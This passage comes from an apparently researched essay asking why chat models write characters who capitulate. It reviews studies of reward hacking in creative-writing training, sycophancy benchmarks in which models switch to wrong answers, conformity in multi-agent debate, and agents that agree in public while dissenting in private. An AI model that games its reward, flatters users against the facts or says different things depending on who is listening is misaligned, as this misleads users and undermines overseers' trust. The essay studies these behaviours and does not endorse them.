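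In one run, the reward model's score was the only reward. To check whether the stories were really improving, Baldo and colleagues had another chat model, GLM 5.2, grade them on the EQ-Bench creative-writing benchmark. The benchmark score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and fell to 54.8 by the last step, while the reward model's scores kept rising. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

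The other run used their method, Dynalize. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 received 32 recent stories, two from each of 16 groups, with their scores and labels showing whether each was above or below its group's average. It was asked to find flaws in the high-scoring stories that the low-scoring ones lacked, and to describe each precisely enough to check in a single story. A flaw needed evidence from at least two groups to count. A smaller model then checked every new story against the current list and took off 0.5 points for each flaw it found, as in the last two columns of the table above.

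This run peaked at 62.1 on the benchmark and ended at 60.5, which is 5.7 points above the reward-only run. Its reward score averaged 10.93 over the last 50 steps, compared with 12.19 for the reward-only run. The penalties therefore lowered the reward score but produced stories that GLM 5.2 rated more highly.

GLM 5.2 listed 15 flaws over the 200 steps. At step 95 it added "Antagonist or skeptic immediate conversion", in which an authority figure, villain or sceptic confronts the main character and adopts the main character's view within the same scene. There is no sustained conflict or believable motive, and the convert is often in tears or awe after a short speech. Daniel does much the same in line 6 of the invented draft.

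Another flaw, from step 135, removes a conflict without anyone giving way. The main character feels guilty about having done harm, but then a stranger arrives and reveals that the act saved many more lives, so the moral problem disappears before the character has to face it.

The high-scoring stories still contained a lot of conflict. GLM 5.2 also listed among their faults villains and confrontations that piled up without advancing the plot, and heroes whose importance grew to cosmic proportions. A reward can evidently favour stories full of fighting in which opponents still give in when the hero makes a speech.

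### What the experiment leaves open

The pattern appeared in stories that the reward model scored highly, but this doesn't prove that the pattern itself raised the scores. A conversion usually comes with a stirring speech and an emotional ending, and either could have raised them instead. Baldo and colleagues did not run the cleaner test, which would compare the scores of two versions of the same story that differ only in whether the opponent surrenders.

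The starting model was a finished chat model, so it may already have written such conversions before this training began. To tell whether the training made them more common, we would need to compare their frequency at the start and end of the reward-only run. Baldo and colleagues give the frequency of each flaw in fiction only in a chart, and their text doesn't mention a change for this one. They give more detail about a second experiment, in which the model acted as a counsellor. Under the reward alone, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize it rose in the same way until a penalty for it took effect. This shows that a reward model can spread a verbal tic and that a penalty can hold it back, but it doesn't show that the same is true of conversions in fiction.

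GLM 5.2 also found the conversions in the run with penalties. By step 95 it had already written nine other penalties, including some against overlong stories and sentimental epilogues. A model penalized for long stories might well make its villains give up sooner, so the penalties could have encouraged the pattern.

The benchmark adds little on this point. A fall of about four points could come from the galactic vocabulary, the padding or the fragments of garbled text that GLM 5.2 also identified. Sui and colleagues observed that the benchmark has no criterion for tension. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also scored the stories, which could favour the run with penalties. Baldo and colleagues confirmed the counselling result with two other judge models, but they report no such check for fiction.

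Showing the reward model better examples, such as pairs in which the story with the sudden conversion loses, may not fix the problem. Baldo and colleagues tried the equivalent for counselling. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected reply had one of the known flaws, retrained the reward model and started again. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and this time GLM 5.2 found mostly different flaws. If fiction behaves the same way, a reward model that gives instant conversions lower scores may still favour some other easy way to end a quarrel.

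### Weddings, and whether raters reward warmth

An early anecdote shows how rewarding pleasant language can change a plot. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by janus, then a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, recounts an accident that Paul Christiano had told janus about from his time at OpenAI. A GPT model had trained for too long against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the story's opening, the model eventually arrived at a wedding party. It usually found a plausible route there, but in at least one case it ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

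The story is second-hand, and janus introduces it as "something like this". OpenAI tested only fiction prompts and, as far as Christiano knew, never investigated further. The anecdote is still useful because the model was rewarded for positive language, not for weddings, and it changed the events of its stories to include more positive language. For example, siblings who have just made up can say more positive things to each other than siblings who are about to meet in court.

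But the reward in the anecdote measured sentiment, not people's preferences. If raters hardly care about warmth, ordinary preference training would exert much less pressure of this kind. Oprea and Bâra looked for such a preference in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of about 169,000 pairs of assistant replies. Being chosen had a correlation of 0.017 with positive sentiment and −0.007 with markers of politeness, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Chosen replies expressed joy or love slightly more often, and rejected replies were slightly more often angry. These differences are too small for a general taste for warmth to explain much of the raters' choices.

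The dataset consists of replies to users, not stories, and raters may want different things from the two. A weak preference can also matter in training if it is consistent across thousands of otherwise close comparisons. Oprea and Bâra argue that features with little influence on their own can have more when combined. They tested this by training reward models but did not then train a chat model, so we don't know whether its tone would have changed.

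One of their examples suggests a narrower possibility, that a model trained to reply like a counsellor might also write characters who talk like one. A user writes that getting drunk makes them feel much better. In the rejected reply, the assistant says it is glad that the user enjoys drinking. The chosen reply disagrees with the user in a counsellor's language, suggesting deep breaths and mindfulness. Daniel's "I've been holding on to the past" would fit this manner well, but one pair of replies can't show that models carry it over to their characters.

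### Does safety training discourage hostile characters?

Developers also train chat models not to abuse people, and the training might not distinguish between an assistant who insults its user and a character who insults her brother. A program that scores text for toxicity would probably count the word "parasite" as toxic in either case. If the reward depended partly on such scores, or on raters who reacted the same way, drafts with vicious dialogue would earn less reward than drafts with mild dialogue.

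In HH-RLHF, Oprea and Bâra found that nearly all replies had very low toxicity, but that the rejected ones included more extreme cases. When they gave their best reward model a toxicity score for each reply as well as its text, its ROC-AUC, which measures how reliably it ranks chosen replies above rejected ones, rose from 0.74 to 0.80. Random guessing would score 0.5. None of the other features helped as much.

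The gain from toxicity may reflect how the reward model works more than any tendency of raters to punish hostility, because the same test also shows gains from features that barely differ between chosen and rejected replies. Adding a measure of how closely the reply matched the prompt raised the figure to 0.79, although the measure's distribution was almost identical in both groups. The dataset also concerns an assistant speaking for itself rather than writing characters. To learn whether safety training softens fiction, researchers would need to train one model with the safety data and one without, then ask both to write the same family quarrel.

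### Reward models that can't judge characters

Reward models may also fail to detect when a character behaves unbelievably. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *StoryAlign* with 1,133 story prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. They sorted the prompts by the quality that most clearly separated the preferred story from the others, which was characterisation for 215 prompts.

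| Model | All stories (% correct) | Characterisation (% correct) | Fluency (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 14.9 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 32.7 | 22.8 | 40.0 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 49.7 | 44.2 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 66.3 | 66.0 | 73.3 |
| StoryReward-Qwen | 75.0 | 71.6 | 74.2 |

The first three rows are general-purpose reward models, the kind developers use in post-training. Xia and colleagues tested eight of them. On characterisation, five scored between 21.9% and 26.5%, which is no better than guessing given the number of cases. Two did worse, and only ArmoRM did clearly better. Training a chat model on such scores does little to teach it to give Daniel a believable motive.

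However, poor judgement of characters doesn't explain a preference for agreeable ones, because random errors would favour a character who walks out as often as one who reconciles. Better judgement might have counteracted a bias toward harmony, but something else would still have to cause that bias.

Another finding by Xia and colleagues could explain that pressure. The reward models did much worse when the preferred story was by a human and the rejected ones were by chat models, which suggests that they tend to score generated stories too highly. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4's plots ended badly less often than human ones. If that holds for generated stories in general, a reward model that favours them will also tend to favour happier endings. Each step is plausible, but Xia and colleagues did not examine how the stories ended.

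The labels may also favor GPT-4o, whose preferences could resemble those of the models that helped produce them. Four chat models voted on which generated story was best, and people then checked the result or, where the models strongly disagreed, chose the story themselves.

The last row of the table shows that training can reduce this weakness. Xia and colleagues made StoryReward-Qwen by training Qwen3-8B, a small chat model, on about 100,000 pairs of stories, which raised its accuracy on characterisation from 47.0% to 71.6%. For about 30,000 of the pairs, they used a human-written story as the preferred version and had a language model make a worse version, for instance by rewriting only the ending. The same technique could produce pairs in which the worse version has an opponent who gives in too soon.

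Which characters a reward model favours also depends on whose taste it learns. LitBench supplied the reward in Baldo and colleagues' experiment, and its preferences come from Reddit, according to Xia and colleagues. People who read stories there for fun may enjoy seeing a sceptic humbled, while raters who compare an assistant's answers all day could have quite different tastes.

### The pull of the familiar

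Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators have a typicality bias, a systematic preference for familiar text. They found signs of it in existing preference datasets and argue that it plays a central part in mode collapse, in which a model's responses become too similar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the finding more precisely, saying that annotators favour responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model that learned the annotators' preferences perfectly would also learn this bias.

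Even a small bias can make preference training favor characters who give in. Suppose a reconciliation and a walkout are equally well written, but the reconciliation gets an extra 0.2 points for being familiar. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose it 55% of the time. Few people would notice that lean in a set of comparisons. But once it is part of the reward, every reconciliation scores 0.2 points higher than an equally good walkout.

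Typicality bias explains why stories are alike better than it explains why characters agree. It favours agreement only when agreement is the familiar option, as it may be in a family scene. But when OLMo's base model continued stories from *The New Yorker*, it wrote far more anger than the chat model made from it. If angry continuations were the likely ones, a preference for likely text should have kept them. What annotators find familiar may differ from what a base model tends to write, though, and the average of many continuations may not resemble the single most likely one. Still, some other preference probably has to combine with typicality bias to turn a quarrel into a reconciliation.

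The narrowing is not inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, depending on the dataset, some models produce more varied responses than the human text they should match, and that fine-tuning can correct too little variety as well as too much.

Chat models now often replace human raters, which could make the problem worse if each round of post-training strengthened their preference for predictable prose. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but hardly changes its preferences as a judge, which is evidence against such a feedback loop. Model judges may still have poor taste to begin with. The paper cites earlier work in which a judge preferred typical AI style to the unpredictability of human writers.

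Human preferences can also enter a model before preference optimisation begins. The main example in janus's post was text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that gave strikingly repetitive answers. janus, like many others, blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but later added a correction after learning that OpenAI had not used it for that model. A 2023 reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, and reports more collapse in it than in models trained with RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on responses that raters liked can therefore pass on the raters' tastes. Much of the anger in OLMo disappeared at SFT, but the stage alone doesn't show whether human preferences were responsible.

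### The need to finish

A user who asks for a scene usually gets one response, and a rater or reward model judges that response on its own. A scene that ends mid-quarrel may look unfinished, whereas a novelist could resolve the quarrel chapters later. An instruction to bring the story to a conclusion reduced the anger in stories from OLMo's base model without further training, so a reward for complete stories would probably have an effect too.

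Lack of space is a less likely explanation. In the run with penalties, GLM 5.2 flagged high-scoring stories for running to more than 2,000 or 2,500 words, often well past their natural ending. These stories had ample room for a long argument but used it for epilogues. A fairer test of whether the need to finish matters would be to request the first chapter of a novel in some prompts and a complete story in others, then compare how often the opponents give in.

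Scoring several responses together may not stop characters from giving in early, even though an early surrender leaves them with nothing to argue about later. Baldo and colleagues tried something similar in counselling. Their model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and its reward was the average score over all of them. The reward rose, but the benchmark score still fell. This result may not carry over to fiction, because a counsellor isn't supposed to keep a conflict going.

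### Written rules and learned rewards

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A rule affects the siblings' scene only once someone has turned it into training examples, comparisons or scores, or has put it in the model's instructions. A rule that permits cruel or stubborn characters means the model need not refuse to write them, but it doesn't make drafts with such characters score well. If a user asks for a family argument without specifying the ending, a draft in which Daniel walks out and one in which he gives in could both satisfy the same rule, and the reward model's scores would still determine which becomes more likely.

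## Is it the same tendency as agreeing with the user?

Writing characters who agree and agreeing with the user may be overlapping tendencies, but no published study seems to have tested whether they share a cause. Chat models give way to users who push back and to other agents in debates, though an agent can have a sensible reason to give way. A script also usually contains no user opinion to agree with, and the models that yield most to users don't seem to write the fiction with the least conflict.

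### What a shared cause would predict

Suppose post-training gives a model one general tendency to agree, so that it accepts a user's wrong answer when the user insists and also writes scenes in which Daniel agrees to sell the house because Ruth tells him to. Models that flatter users more should then write more characters who give in. Training that makes a model less sycophantic should also make its characters harder to persuade, even if the training included no fiction.

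A test of either prediction would have to specify the kind of sycophancy, because a model could show one kind often and another rarely. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several kinds that researchers have measured, including agreeing with false claims, endorsing what a user did in a personal conflict and supporting a user's political views.

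Current models differ enough in sycophancy for such a test. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy over several turns, found failure rates of 38–42% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 57–64% for GLM 5.3 and 67–72% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each range covers three different models playing the user, so the differences don't depend much on which model plays that part. Researchers would only need to have all three tested models write the same family quarrels and count how often the characters give in. If one habit causes both sycophancy and agreeable characters, the siblings Gemini writes should give in more often than the ones DeepSeek writes.

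Existing figures allow a much rougher comparison. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven chat models multiple-choice questions, then suggested a new answer that was always wrong. The table shows how often four of the models changed their answers to medical diagnosis questions. It also shows the share of sentences that Li and colleagues labelled as conflict, surprise or curiosity when a model from the same family continued stories from *The New Yorker*.

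| Family | Switched to the wrong answer (%) | Conflict, surprise or curiosity in fiction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 13.1 | 20.7 |
| Llama | 27.1 | 35.3 |
| Gemma | 41.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen | 52.3 | 38.9 |

If the two tendencies shared a cause, the second column should fall as the first rises. But OLMo yields least to users and writes the flattest fiction, while Qwen yields most and has the highest share in the second column. This comparison doesn't support the first prediction, though it is too crude to refute a shared cause. It covers only four families, the two studies used different versions or sizes of some models, and an angry sentence doesn't show that an opponent holds out.

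### Do reward models favour flattery?

If preference training causes both tendencies, the preferences behind it should favour flattery. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 queries that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For each query, a language model wrote two versions of an answer that differed mainly in how much they agreed with the user. Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three chat models acting as judges then compared the same kind of pairs.

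People and reward models each chose the flattering version about half the time, so on average neither group preferred flattery. The chat models chose it about 75–85% of the time. Although the reward models' overall rate was similar to people's, their choices differed from the human majority's on roughly two pairs in five.

This supports a shared cause less strongly than the paper's title might suggest. The pressure would be strongest where developers let chat models, rather than people, choose the better response. Bharadwaj and colleagues single out two examples of bias in 2,500 human comparisons from the reward models' training data. People preferred lists, choosing the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had them, and slightly preferred jargon.

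Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons in which the rejected answer was flattering, retrained the reward models and found that the new versions favoured flattery less. They did not go on to train chat models, but doing so could test the second prediction. Researchers could train one chat model on the original scores and another on the adjusted ones, then have both write the siblings' quarrel. If Daniel gave in equally often in both versions, a shared cause would look doubtful.

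### Personality tests and agreeable personas

Psychologists call people agreeable if they trust others, cooperate and avoid conflict. Agreeableness is one of the "Big Five" personality traits, which researchers now measure in language models using questionnaires designed for people.

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, come closest to connecting the trait with sycophancy. They wrote 275 personas, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave them to 13 open chat models with up to 20 billion parameters. Each model first rated every persona on 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. It then played the persona in reply to 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement. A program scored each reply by key words and patterns, with 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement.

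In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas agreed with the user more, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. The largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, showed the reverse (−0.48). (The abstract puts the largest difference between the more and less agreeable personas at 2.33 standard deviations, but the results table puts it at 1.28.)

The correlation shows that a model flatters the user more when playing a kind person than when playing a harsh one. A good actor should do this, so we can infer little from it about whether the assistant's own manner carries over into its roles. Comparing the personas with the same models answering as plain assistants is more informative. In the nine models with a positive correlation, the personas on average agreed with the user less than the plain assistant did. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 0.36 as an assistant and an average of 0.05 in a role.

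Many of the personas were designed to be disagreeable, which lowers the average. But 99.3% of Llama's personas agreed less than the plain assistant, and these must include nearly all the accommodating mediators. Giving these models a character to play reduced their sycophancy. OLMo 3 7B had the lowest score of the plain assistants, at 0.12, so sycophancy again seems an unlikely cause of flat fiction from OLMo.

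Shah and colleagues cite one study in which models filled in these questionnaires with humanlike consistency and another in which models tended to agree with whatever statement they had to rate. If every statement described a kind person, that tendency would make any model look agreeable. In Shah and colleagues' version, half the statements describe the opposite and are scored in reverse, so adding one point to every rating doesn't change the total. A harder problem is that the same model rated each persona and then played it, so the correlation may partly reflect the model interpreting the description the same way both times. Even a chat model that rates itself as very agreeable might write a convincing bully, because a questionnaire doesn't test how it writes fiction.

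### Agents that give way to each other

In multi-agent debate, several model instances answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used version of the method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They noticed that the agents were relatively "agreeable", "perhaps as a result of instruction tuning" or RLHF. This was an early suggestion, made in passing, that post-training may make agents agreeable. Du and colleagues mainly used a ChatGPT-based model and did not compare it with its base model.

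*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* attributes the agents' sycophancy to a bias acquired in training, without the "perhaps", but doesn't test this either. In its experiments, two or three agents based on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B debated multiple-choice questions for five rounds. The main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers debates in which the agents disagree at the start and at least one of them is right. It is the share of these debates that don't end with all agents agreeing on the right answer.

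The rate was 86% for two Llama agents answering common-sense questions and 49% for three. These figures include debates in which the agents remained divided, so they don't measure only how often agents gave in. An agent that abandons a right answer raises the rate, but so does one that keeps defending a wrong answer. The two Llama agents' accuracy was 83.7%, only slightly lower than the 85.0% of a single agent.

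The more often agents abandoned a right answer during a disagreement, the higher GPT-5-mini scored them for echoing others without reasoning of their own (a correlation of 0.90 across the different debates). However, GPT-5-mini's instructions defined sycophancy partly as changing an answer to match the others, so the two measures overlap by definition.

None of this shows whether the agents that yielded most would also flatter a user. The debate prompt presents the other agents' answers as "additional advice" and asks each agent to use them to update its own. An agent that follows the advice may be deferring to its peers, to the person who wrote the prompt, or to both. But when a model writes the whole dialogue in one pass, Ruth's words never reach it as a message from anyone else, so a habit of deferring to incoming messages would not by itself explain why Daniel gives in.

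### Consensus without anyone yielding

Agents can also reach a consensus without giving way at all. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had groups of agents choose between two options with no right answer, such as the symbols O and I. They then saw one another's choices and chose again over several rounds. A model borrowed from the physics of magnets predicts the group's average choice. In simplified form, it is

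m′ = tanh((c × m + b) ÷ T)

Here m is the average choice in one round, from −1 (everyone chooses I) to 1 (everyone chooses O), and m′ is the average in the next round. The pull of the other agents is c, the bias all agents share is b, and the sampling temperature T sets how random each choice is. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Suppose a group starts evenly divided, with a pull of 1 and a slight bias of 0.05. At a temperature of 0.5, the average climbs over five rounds to 0.10, 0.29, 0.59, 0.86 and 0.95, by which point about 97% of the choices are the same. At a temperature of 2, the average never rises above 0.05. Okawa found the same general pattern in the experiments, where groups at low temperatures turned small biases into near-unanimity within a few rounds.

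If the pull is zero and the agents share a strong bias of 1, about 98% of them immediately make the same choice at a temperature of 0.5, although none has influenced another. Full agreement in a group therefore does not prove that any of the agents is agreeable, particularly if they are copies of one model.

Okawa estimated the pull separately for each model, using a task in which agents assigned jobs to a man or a woman. The pull was strongest for DeepSeek V3 and negative for the GPT models, which tended to move away from the others' choices. These are all chat models, so post-training doesn't always produce agents that conform. Okawa also prompted some agents to be more sycophantic. This should strengthen the pull, but the paper reports that it weakened consensus and calls that consistent with the theory. The result is hard to use until someone resolves this contradiction.

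The number of agents on each side matters too. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe blind conformity as a minority abandoning its reasoning to match the majority, and treat it as a product of the group rather than a flaw in one agent. They try to prevent it by controlling which of the others' answers each agent reads. Daniel faces a similar majority by the end of the siblings' scene, though Peter gives way only after Daniel does.

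### When giving way is reasonable

An agent that changes its mind may simply have learned something. In an example from Du and colleagues, two agents count the gems in a treasure chest. One says 225 and the other 595. The first reads the other's working, corrects part of its own, arrives at 560 and then accepts 595, the correct answer. With three agents and two rounds, debate raised accuracy in arithmetic to 81.8%, compared with 67.0% for one agent and 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. The agents could not have gained this much without considering each other's answers, but prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

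Doubt also makes models yield to users. Guo and colleagues measured it by asking each question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and recording how the answers varied:

H = −Σ p(a) × log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of times the model chose answer a, and the sum covers all the answers. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits its answers equally between two options. The researchers then presented the question with fewer options, let the model choose, and suggested the new wrong answer.

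When H was 0, the seven models switched in 10–29% of cases on average, depending on the subject. When H was above 0, they switched in 30–40%. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions, where the rate rose from 7% to 77%. Guo and colleagues conclude that researchers who count every switch as sycophancy overestimate it.

They attribute the switches at H = 0 to sycophancy acquired in training. This is plausible, since the models gave up an answer they had given every time, but the study included no base models, so it cannot show where the tendency came from. It also doesn't show that yielding when unsure is wise, because the user's suggestion was always wrong. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4–11% of their answers when asked only "Are you sure?" and 15–34% when the user asserted something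 false. The models may treat the question as a sign that they were wrong.

Some evidence contradicts the suggestion that post-training made agents agreeable. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models conform to a majority more when they are uncertain, but that instruction-tuned models conform less than others. If instruction tuning made models yield to their peers, the instruction-tuned models should have conformed more. The study tested older models, however, and later preference training could still have a different effect.

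Uncertainty about facts doesn't explain Daniel's surrender very well. He is defending his wish to keep his home, not a guess at the number of gems in a chest, and his sister's wish to sell is no evidence that his own is wrong. The model might, however, be uncertain about Daniel himself. If the user supplies only two sentences about him, the model has little information about how long he would hold out, and it could fall back on a default ending. None of the studies above measured this kind of uncertainty.

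### Who is listening?

Agreement can also depend on who in the scene hears it. For *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) ran 750 conversations between pairs of role-playing agents about a promotion, a political endorsement or the submission of a manuscript. In every turn, each agent answered once off the record and once in public. The agents were told that their partner would never see the off-the-record answer, and only the public one entered the conversation. No agent was told to agree or to win.

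With no added social pressure, the targeted agent's two answers took different sides 2.8% of the time. This rose to 39.9% when the background made agreeing useful to the agent or disagreeing harmful to it, for instance because it depended on someone else's support. The rate was about 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9% for Claude Opus 4.6. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is independent, because it could give way in both answers. In one off-the-record answer about a promotion, an agent explained that it had "publicly aligned with the committee" to honour its sponsor's influence, though it still found the evidence insufficient.

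In Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' experiments, a model can write one person who concedes in public and dissents in private. They don't treat the private answers as the model's true beliefs, and the point about fiction doesn't require it. Pleasing the user can't easily explain the difference, since both answers go to whoever runs the experiment and only the audience within the scene changes. A uniformly agreeable manner doesn't explain it either. The agent may not be capitulating at all, because the background in these experiments practically supplied a motive for conceding in public. Daniel has no such motive for his surrender in the harmonious draft.

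### Three hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that characters agree because the model tends to say what the user wants to hear. This fits the factual questions, in which the model drops its answer when a user pushes back, and may fit debates in which each agent receives the other's words in a prompt. It fits scripts badly, because the user who asks for the siblings' scene has not said who should win, and if the user requested a bitter feud, a model with this tendency should write one. The model may write agreeable characters because users generally enjoy them, but preference training can teach it readers' taste in stories without teaching it to agree with people.

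The second hypothesis is that the assistant's agreeableness affects every character the model plays. Marks and colleagues' account of the Assistant and their finding that a chat model's preferences can affect a coin flip in text written from the user's side make this plausible. It would explain why characters make peace when the user has expressed no opinion, and why simulated survey groups converge when there is no plot to resolve. But Shah and colleagues' personas were mostly less agreeable than the plain assistant, and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' agents could dissent in private, so the assistant's influence would have to be selective. It might leave a character's manner unchanged and appear only when someone has to concede, as with the villains in Baldo and colleagues' experiment who fight the hero and then convert after a speech.

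The third is that the model has learned a convention that short stories about quarrels end in reconciliation. This would explain the quick recoveries in GPT-4's film plots and the predictable endings of other chat models' stories without assuming an agreeable personality. It doesn't explain why agents abandon correct answers to multiple-choice questions or why their ratings of astrology converge. Human fiction also can't be the only source of the convention, because OLMo's base model wrote angrier stories than the chat model made from it. Post-training, or the prompts that chat models receive, would have to strengthen it.

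Researchers could tell the hypotheses apart by changing one thing at a time in the siblings' scene and counting how often Daniel gives in. The table shows the results to expect for each hypothesis if it were the only true one.

| Change | Pleasing the user | Agreeable assistant | Story convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user says that Daniel is right to stay | He gives in less | Little change | Little change |
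| The user asks for an extract from a meeting that continues next week | Little change | Little change | He gives in less |
| Developers train the model to be less sycophantic, using no fiction | He gives in less | He gives in less | Little change |

The second change has some indirect support. The opposite instruction, to bring the story to its conclusion, made the base model's continuations of *New Yorker* stories less angry.

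## Does it matter that one model writes every speaker?

Using one model to write every speaker matters most when the model is given every character's private goal. When one model wrote both sides of a bargaining scene with both goals in its prompt, the characters reached a deal 94% of the time, compared with 30% when two agents were each given only their own character's goal. There is weaker evidence for the other ways a single writer might cause agreement. Writing a whole argument in one response doesn't clearly make the speakers give in more often than writing it message by message. Copies of one model can also stay hostile to each other, and two different models can agree on everything.

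Having a single writer can't be enough to make characters agree, because novelists also know every character's mind and write plenty of feuds that never end. The explanation is still attractive because it needs no training pressure toward agreement. The siblings share one model's knowledge and opinions, and the model continues from lines it has already written.

### One response or one message at a time

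Penzo and colleagues compared one-pass with turn-by-turn generation. They combined 76 statements on divisive topics, such as zoos and the death penalty, with six ways of dividing the speakers into supporters and opponents and three versions of the prompt. Each of their four models used each method to write 75 conversations for every combination, or 102,600 conversations per model and method.

Llama 3.1 produced the required split of supporters and opponents in 19.7% of the conversations it wrote in one pass and 96.8% of those it wrote turn by turn. For Qwen2.5, the shares were 23.0% and 84.0%. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that speakers drift onto the same side when a model writes them all at once. They count the stance the model listed for each speaker, and a speaker with the right label can still give in during the conversation.

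Many one-pass conversations also had the wrong number of speakers, which made the required split impossible. Among those with the right number, about 67% of Llama's and 59% of Qwen's had the right split. The order of the output may explain some of the remaining gap. The requested one-pass format put the dialogue before the list of speakers and stances, whereas in turn-by-turn generation the model produced each speaker and stance before any dialogue. Putting the list first in the one-pass format would make the comparison fairer.

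To judge the speakers' actual behaviour, two people rated 96 conversations and OpenAI's o3-mini rated 800, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Llama 3.1, one pass | Llama 3.1, turn by turn | Qwen2.5, one pass | Qwen2.5, turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance consistency, people | 4.04 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 4.21 |
| Stance consistency, o3-mini | 4.15 | 3.76 | 3.99 | 3.64 |
| Plausible changes of stance, people | 4.29 | 4.73 | 4.33 | 4.42 |
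| Plausible changes of stance, o3-mini | 4.64 | 4.46 | 4.62 | 4.68 |

On consistency, o3-mini rated one-pass generation higher for both models, while the human raters did so only for Llama. Penzo and colleagues define consistency as keeping the assigned stance, but their scale describes whether speakers start with it. Daniel could therefore get full marks even if he refuses to sell in his first line and agrees in his second.

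The other rating comes closer to measuring capitulation. Speakers who never change their minds get full marks, and reversals that nothing in the discussion justifies get low marks. The human raters scored turn-by-turn conversations higher for both models, but only slightly for Qwen, and o3-mini scored Llama's one-pass conversations higher. If writing in one pass causes capitulation, the effect is too small or too uneven to show clearly in these ratings. The ratings also exclude every conversation that broke a requirement, including about 85% of Llama's one-pass output.

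One of the study's sample conversations ends harmoniously without anyone conceding. Four speakers want action on climate change, and two, Mike and Oliver, object to the cost. Oliver still puts economic growth first in his last message. Lily then closes the discussion by proposing that everyone work together on a solution, as if the group had agreed.

### A writer who knows both sides

Both of Penzo and colleagues' methods put every speaker's stance in the model's prompt, so comparing them cannot show what effect that knowledge has. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) tested this effect in *Is this the real life?*, using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B. They used 90 social scenarios in which two characters have private goals, such as buying a chair for $80 from someone asking $100. In one condition, a single model knew both goals and wrote the whole scene. In another, two agents took turns, each knowing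 only its own character's goal. A third condition also used two agents but let each see the other's goals and secrets.

GPT-4 scored how far the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10. With GPT-3.5, the single writer averaged 8.4, the ordinary agents 7.0 and the agents who could see each other's goals 7.5. With Mixtral, the averages were 8.4, 7.5 and 8.3. Knowing the other side's goals closed about a third of the gap for GPT-3.5 and nearly nine tenths of it for Mixtral. In the bargaining scenes, agents who could see each other's goals still scored significantly below the single writer, so writing both parts seems to have some further effect.

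An example from the study shows how knowledge can prevent a quarrel from starting. Naomi has driven for five hours and wants Lena to take over, but Lena wants to rest. In the single writer's version, Naomi yawns, and Lena notices and soon suggests finding a place to stop for a while. The suggestion suits both women, and Lena makes it before either has refused the other anything. Similarly, in line 3 of the invented draft of the siblings' scene, Nora thanks Daniel for all he did for their mother before he has complained that nobody noticed.

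When one model wrote every speaker, the characters also used information they shouldn't have had. In scenes where two strangers try to find out whether they have a mutual friend, the friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation, compared with 39% for the ordinary agents.

The bargaining scenes are the study's most direct evidence on agreement. The single writer's characters nearly always made a deal, while the agents tended to leave when one looked unlikely. The prompts probably account for part of this difference, because the agents' instructions allowed them to leave if they felt uncomfortable or lost patience. The single writer's instructions mentioned leaving only as one of the possible actions, and told the model to finish the script. Zhou and colleagues also made no comparison with human bargainers, so the agents' 30% deal rate could be too low just as easily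 as the writer's 94% could be too high. Both models are now several generations old.

Human raters found the single writer's scenes substantially more natural than the two agents', partly because the agents were long-winded. Preference optimisation on such judgements could therefore reward the single writer's deals by accident, as it might reward Daniel's surrender. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this, but they did train GPT-3.5 on 1,252 single-writer scenes using supervised fine-tuning. When the trained model then played two separate agents, each given only its own goal, the agents' deal rate rose from 30% to 93%.

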